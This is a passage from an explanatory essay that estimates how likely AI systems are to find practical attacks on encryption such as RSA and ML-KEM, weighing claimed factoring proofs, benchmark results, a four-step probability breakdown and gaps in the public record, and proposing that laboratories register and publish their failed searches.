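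#### A better theoretical limit

Google's November result on factoring is a good example of a large theoretical advance that should barely change the estimate. Mathematicians describe the running time of factoring methods with the formula

L[a, c] = exp(c · (ln N)^a · (ln ln N)^(1−a)),

where N is the number to factor. If a is 0, the time grows only as a power of the number's length. If a is 1, it grows exponentially. The best proved result, from 1992, was L[1/2, 1], and Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports that Google's AI system claims to have proved L[1/3, 105].

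The lower exponent is a big step in theory, but the constant of 105 makes the result useless in practice. The number field sieve's constant is about 1.92, as 杨 (2026) points out in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*. Leaving out smaller terms, the new formula guarantees that factoring a 2,048-bit number takes no more than about 2^6383 steps, while trying every possible factor takes at most 2^1024. Google has not proved the sieve's usual speed, although early reports suggested it had. Such a proof would have improved the guarantee for real keys. At this size, the new guarantee is far worse than the one from 1992, and it becomes better only for numbers of about 60 trillion bits, which would take up more than 7 terabytes each.

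Another of Google's papers claims the first proof that a method without random choices can factor in less than exponential time. That matters to theorists, but attackers can use methods that make random choices.

A method that lowered the exponent below 1/3 and had a small constant would be much more worrying. The type of discrete logarithm that collapsed in 2013 began to fail this way. Joux lowered its exponent from 1/3 to 1/4 in February, four months before the quasi-polynomial method appeared. A similar step for factoring would justify a likelihood ratio of at least 10, even if nobody could yet use it to break a key.

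#### Broken candidates and benchmark scores

Another broken candidate should move the estimate only slightly, because candidates often fail without any help from AI. An attack built on a new idea would count for more than one that, like the HAWK attack, combined known tools. Several breaks within a few months would also count for more if the schemes depended on different mathematical problems.

A better score on a benchmark such as CryptanalysisBench is similarly weak evidence. Models will probably keep improving at textbook attacks whether or not there is a fast way to factor large numbers. It would be more informative if a model found specialists' best recent idea without having seen it. No model did this in the benchmark's test on AIMer.

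#### Years of failure

How much a failed search should lower the estimate depends on how likely the search was to find a break if one existed. If five years of AI attacks would have uncovered half of the breaks that would otherwise come later, failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and lowers the estimate from 5 to 2.6 percent. If they would have uncovered only a tenth, the ratio is 0.9 and the estimate falls only to 4.5 percent.

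### Four steps from mathematics to harm

Another way to estimate the risk is to break it into steps and give each one a probability. For harm to occur, a fast attack that runs on ordinary computers must exist, AI must find it in time, it must work at the key sizes people use, and somebody must misuse it before defenders replace the vulnerable algorithm. With illustrative values of 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, the product is about 1.4 percent. The first three steps alone give 4.5 percent, close to the 5 percent starting estimate for a practical break.

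| Step | Sceptical values | Illustrative values | Worried values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fast attack exists | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| AI finds it in time | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| It works at the sizes in use | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Somebody misuses it before replacement | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.06% | 1.4% | 15% |

A sensible person could defend any of these columns, yet the highest product is about 250 times the lowest, so the 1.4 percent is not a precise figure. The breakdown is more useful for showing how a change in one step affects the product. If AI became so good at mathematics that it was certain to find any attack that existed, the illustrative product would rise only to 4.5 percent, because there may be no attack to find. If faster migration cut the chance of misuse from 0.3 to 0.1, the product would fall from 1.4 to 0.45 percent.

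Multiplying the steps' probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Estimating each step separately can give a badly wrong answer, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. For example, a simple attack would be easier to find than a complicated one and more likely to work on real keys. If an AI found it early, defenders would also have less time to replace the algorithm.

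Suppose two scenarios are equally likely. In one, the mathematics makes attacks easier, and the four chances are 0.55, 0.55, 0.8 and 0.5, which multiply to about 12 percent. In the other, the chances are 0.05, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.1, and the product is practically zero. The average chances for the four steps are still 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. But the overall risk is the average of the two products, about 6 percent, which is more than four times the 1.4 percent that comes from multiplying the average chances.

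Some links between the steps reduce the danger. If AI first finds an attack that is too slow to use, defenders get a warning and may replace the algorithm before anyone speeds it up. A responsible laboratory may also find the attack first and help defenders prepare. Neither helps much if several groups have equally capable models, because one of them could find the same attack and keep it secret.

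### What the public record leaves out

All these estimates rely on published work, which may omit both successes and failures. An intelligence agency with a working attack would probably hide it, so the public record may understate how many algorithms are breakable. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British agency GCHQ, worked out the equivalent of RSA in 1973, and the agency didn't reveal this until 1997. Laboratories have more reason to announce a successful attack than failed attempts, so the record may also overstate how good AI is at finding attacks, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

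People also announce results faster than anyone checks them. Леви, citing the website MLQ.ai, reports in *Математика с ИИ ускорилась* that by 30 November the Lean community had confirmed only one of at least 12 proofs that people claimed to have produced with AI. Google released its factoring papers before the files that would let a computer check them. Most of these results may well be correct, but a reader who treats each announcement as confirmed will change the estimate too much.

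Hints from people with private information are harder to weigh. According to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote after the American government's warning on 2 December that the company had been briefed on something that was "a big deal", but that he couldn't give all the details yet. Two days later, *据悉OpenAI与Anthropic的研究结果未危及RSA-2048加密* (2026), a short item from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, relayed a report that the OpenAI and Anthropic findings behind the warning did not endanger RSA-2048.

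Prince is a credible witness that an important unpublished result existed, since Anthropic's lattice papers had already been public for two days. But he might have written the same thing about a quantum attack that needs fewer resources or a flaw in a less important algorithm. His post should therefore raise the estimate of a practical break a little, and the second-hand Chinese report should offset some of that increase.

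A lack of new attacks from an AI lab is also ambiguous evidence. If OpenAI did tell its researchers to stop attacking encryption, this would tell us very little about what its models could do.

Laboratories could make the record much more useful by publishing their failures, as Peikert has asked. A useful entry would name the algorithm and key size, the model, the computing time and the amount of expert help. It would also describe the approaches the model tried and where each one failed. Without these details, readers can't tell whether "Our model couldn't break ML-KEM" refers to two hours with one prompt or six months with a thousand copies.

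Cryptographers could measure how well a model searches for attacks by designing schemes with secret weaknesses and mixing those schemes in with the real targets. If the model found 18 of 20 planted weaknesses, its failure to break ML-KEM would be more reassuring than if it had found two. The planted weaknesses would have to vary in difficulty, because a model that finds every textbook mistake may still miss an attack that needs a new idea.

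To keep failures from going unreported, a laboratory could register each large search before starting it, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. If the target is sensitive, the laboratory could publish a hash of the plan first and release the plan itself later. Adding a long random string to the plan before hashing it would prevent the kind of guessing that exposed Anthropic's title.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group could keep such a register, although according to Mediasat, it hadn't explained by the end of November how it would publish its own findings. A register couldn't show what governments and criminals had found, but it would give outsiders a better idea of how hard the laboratories had looked.
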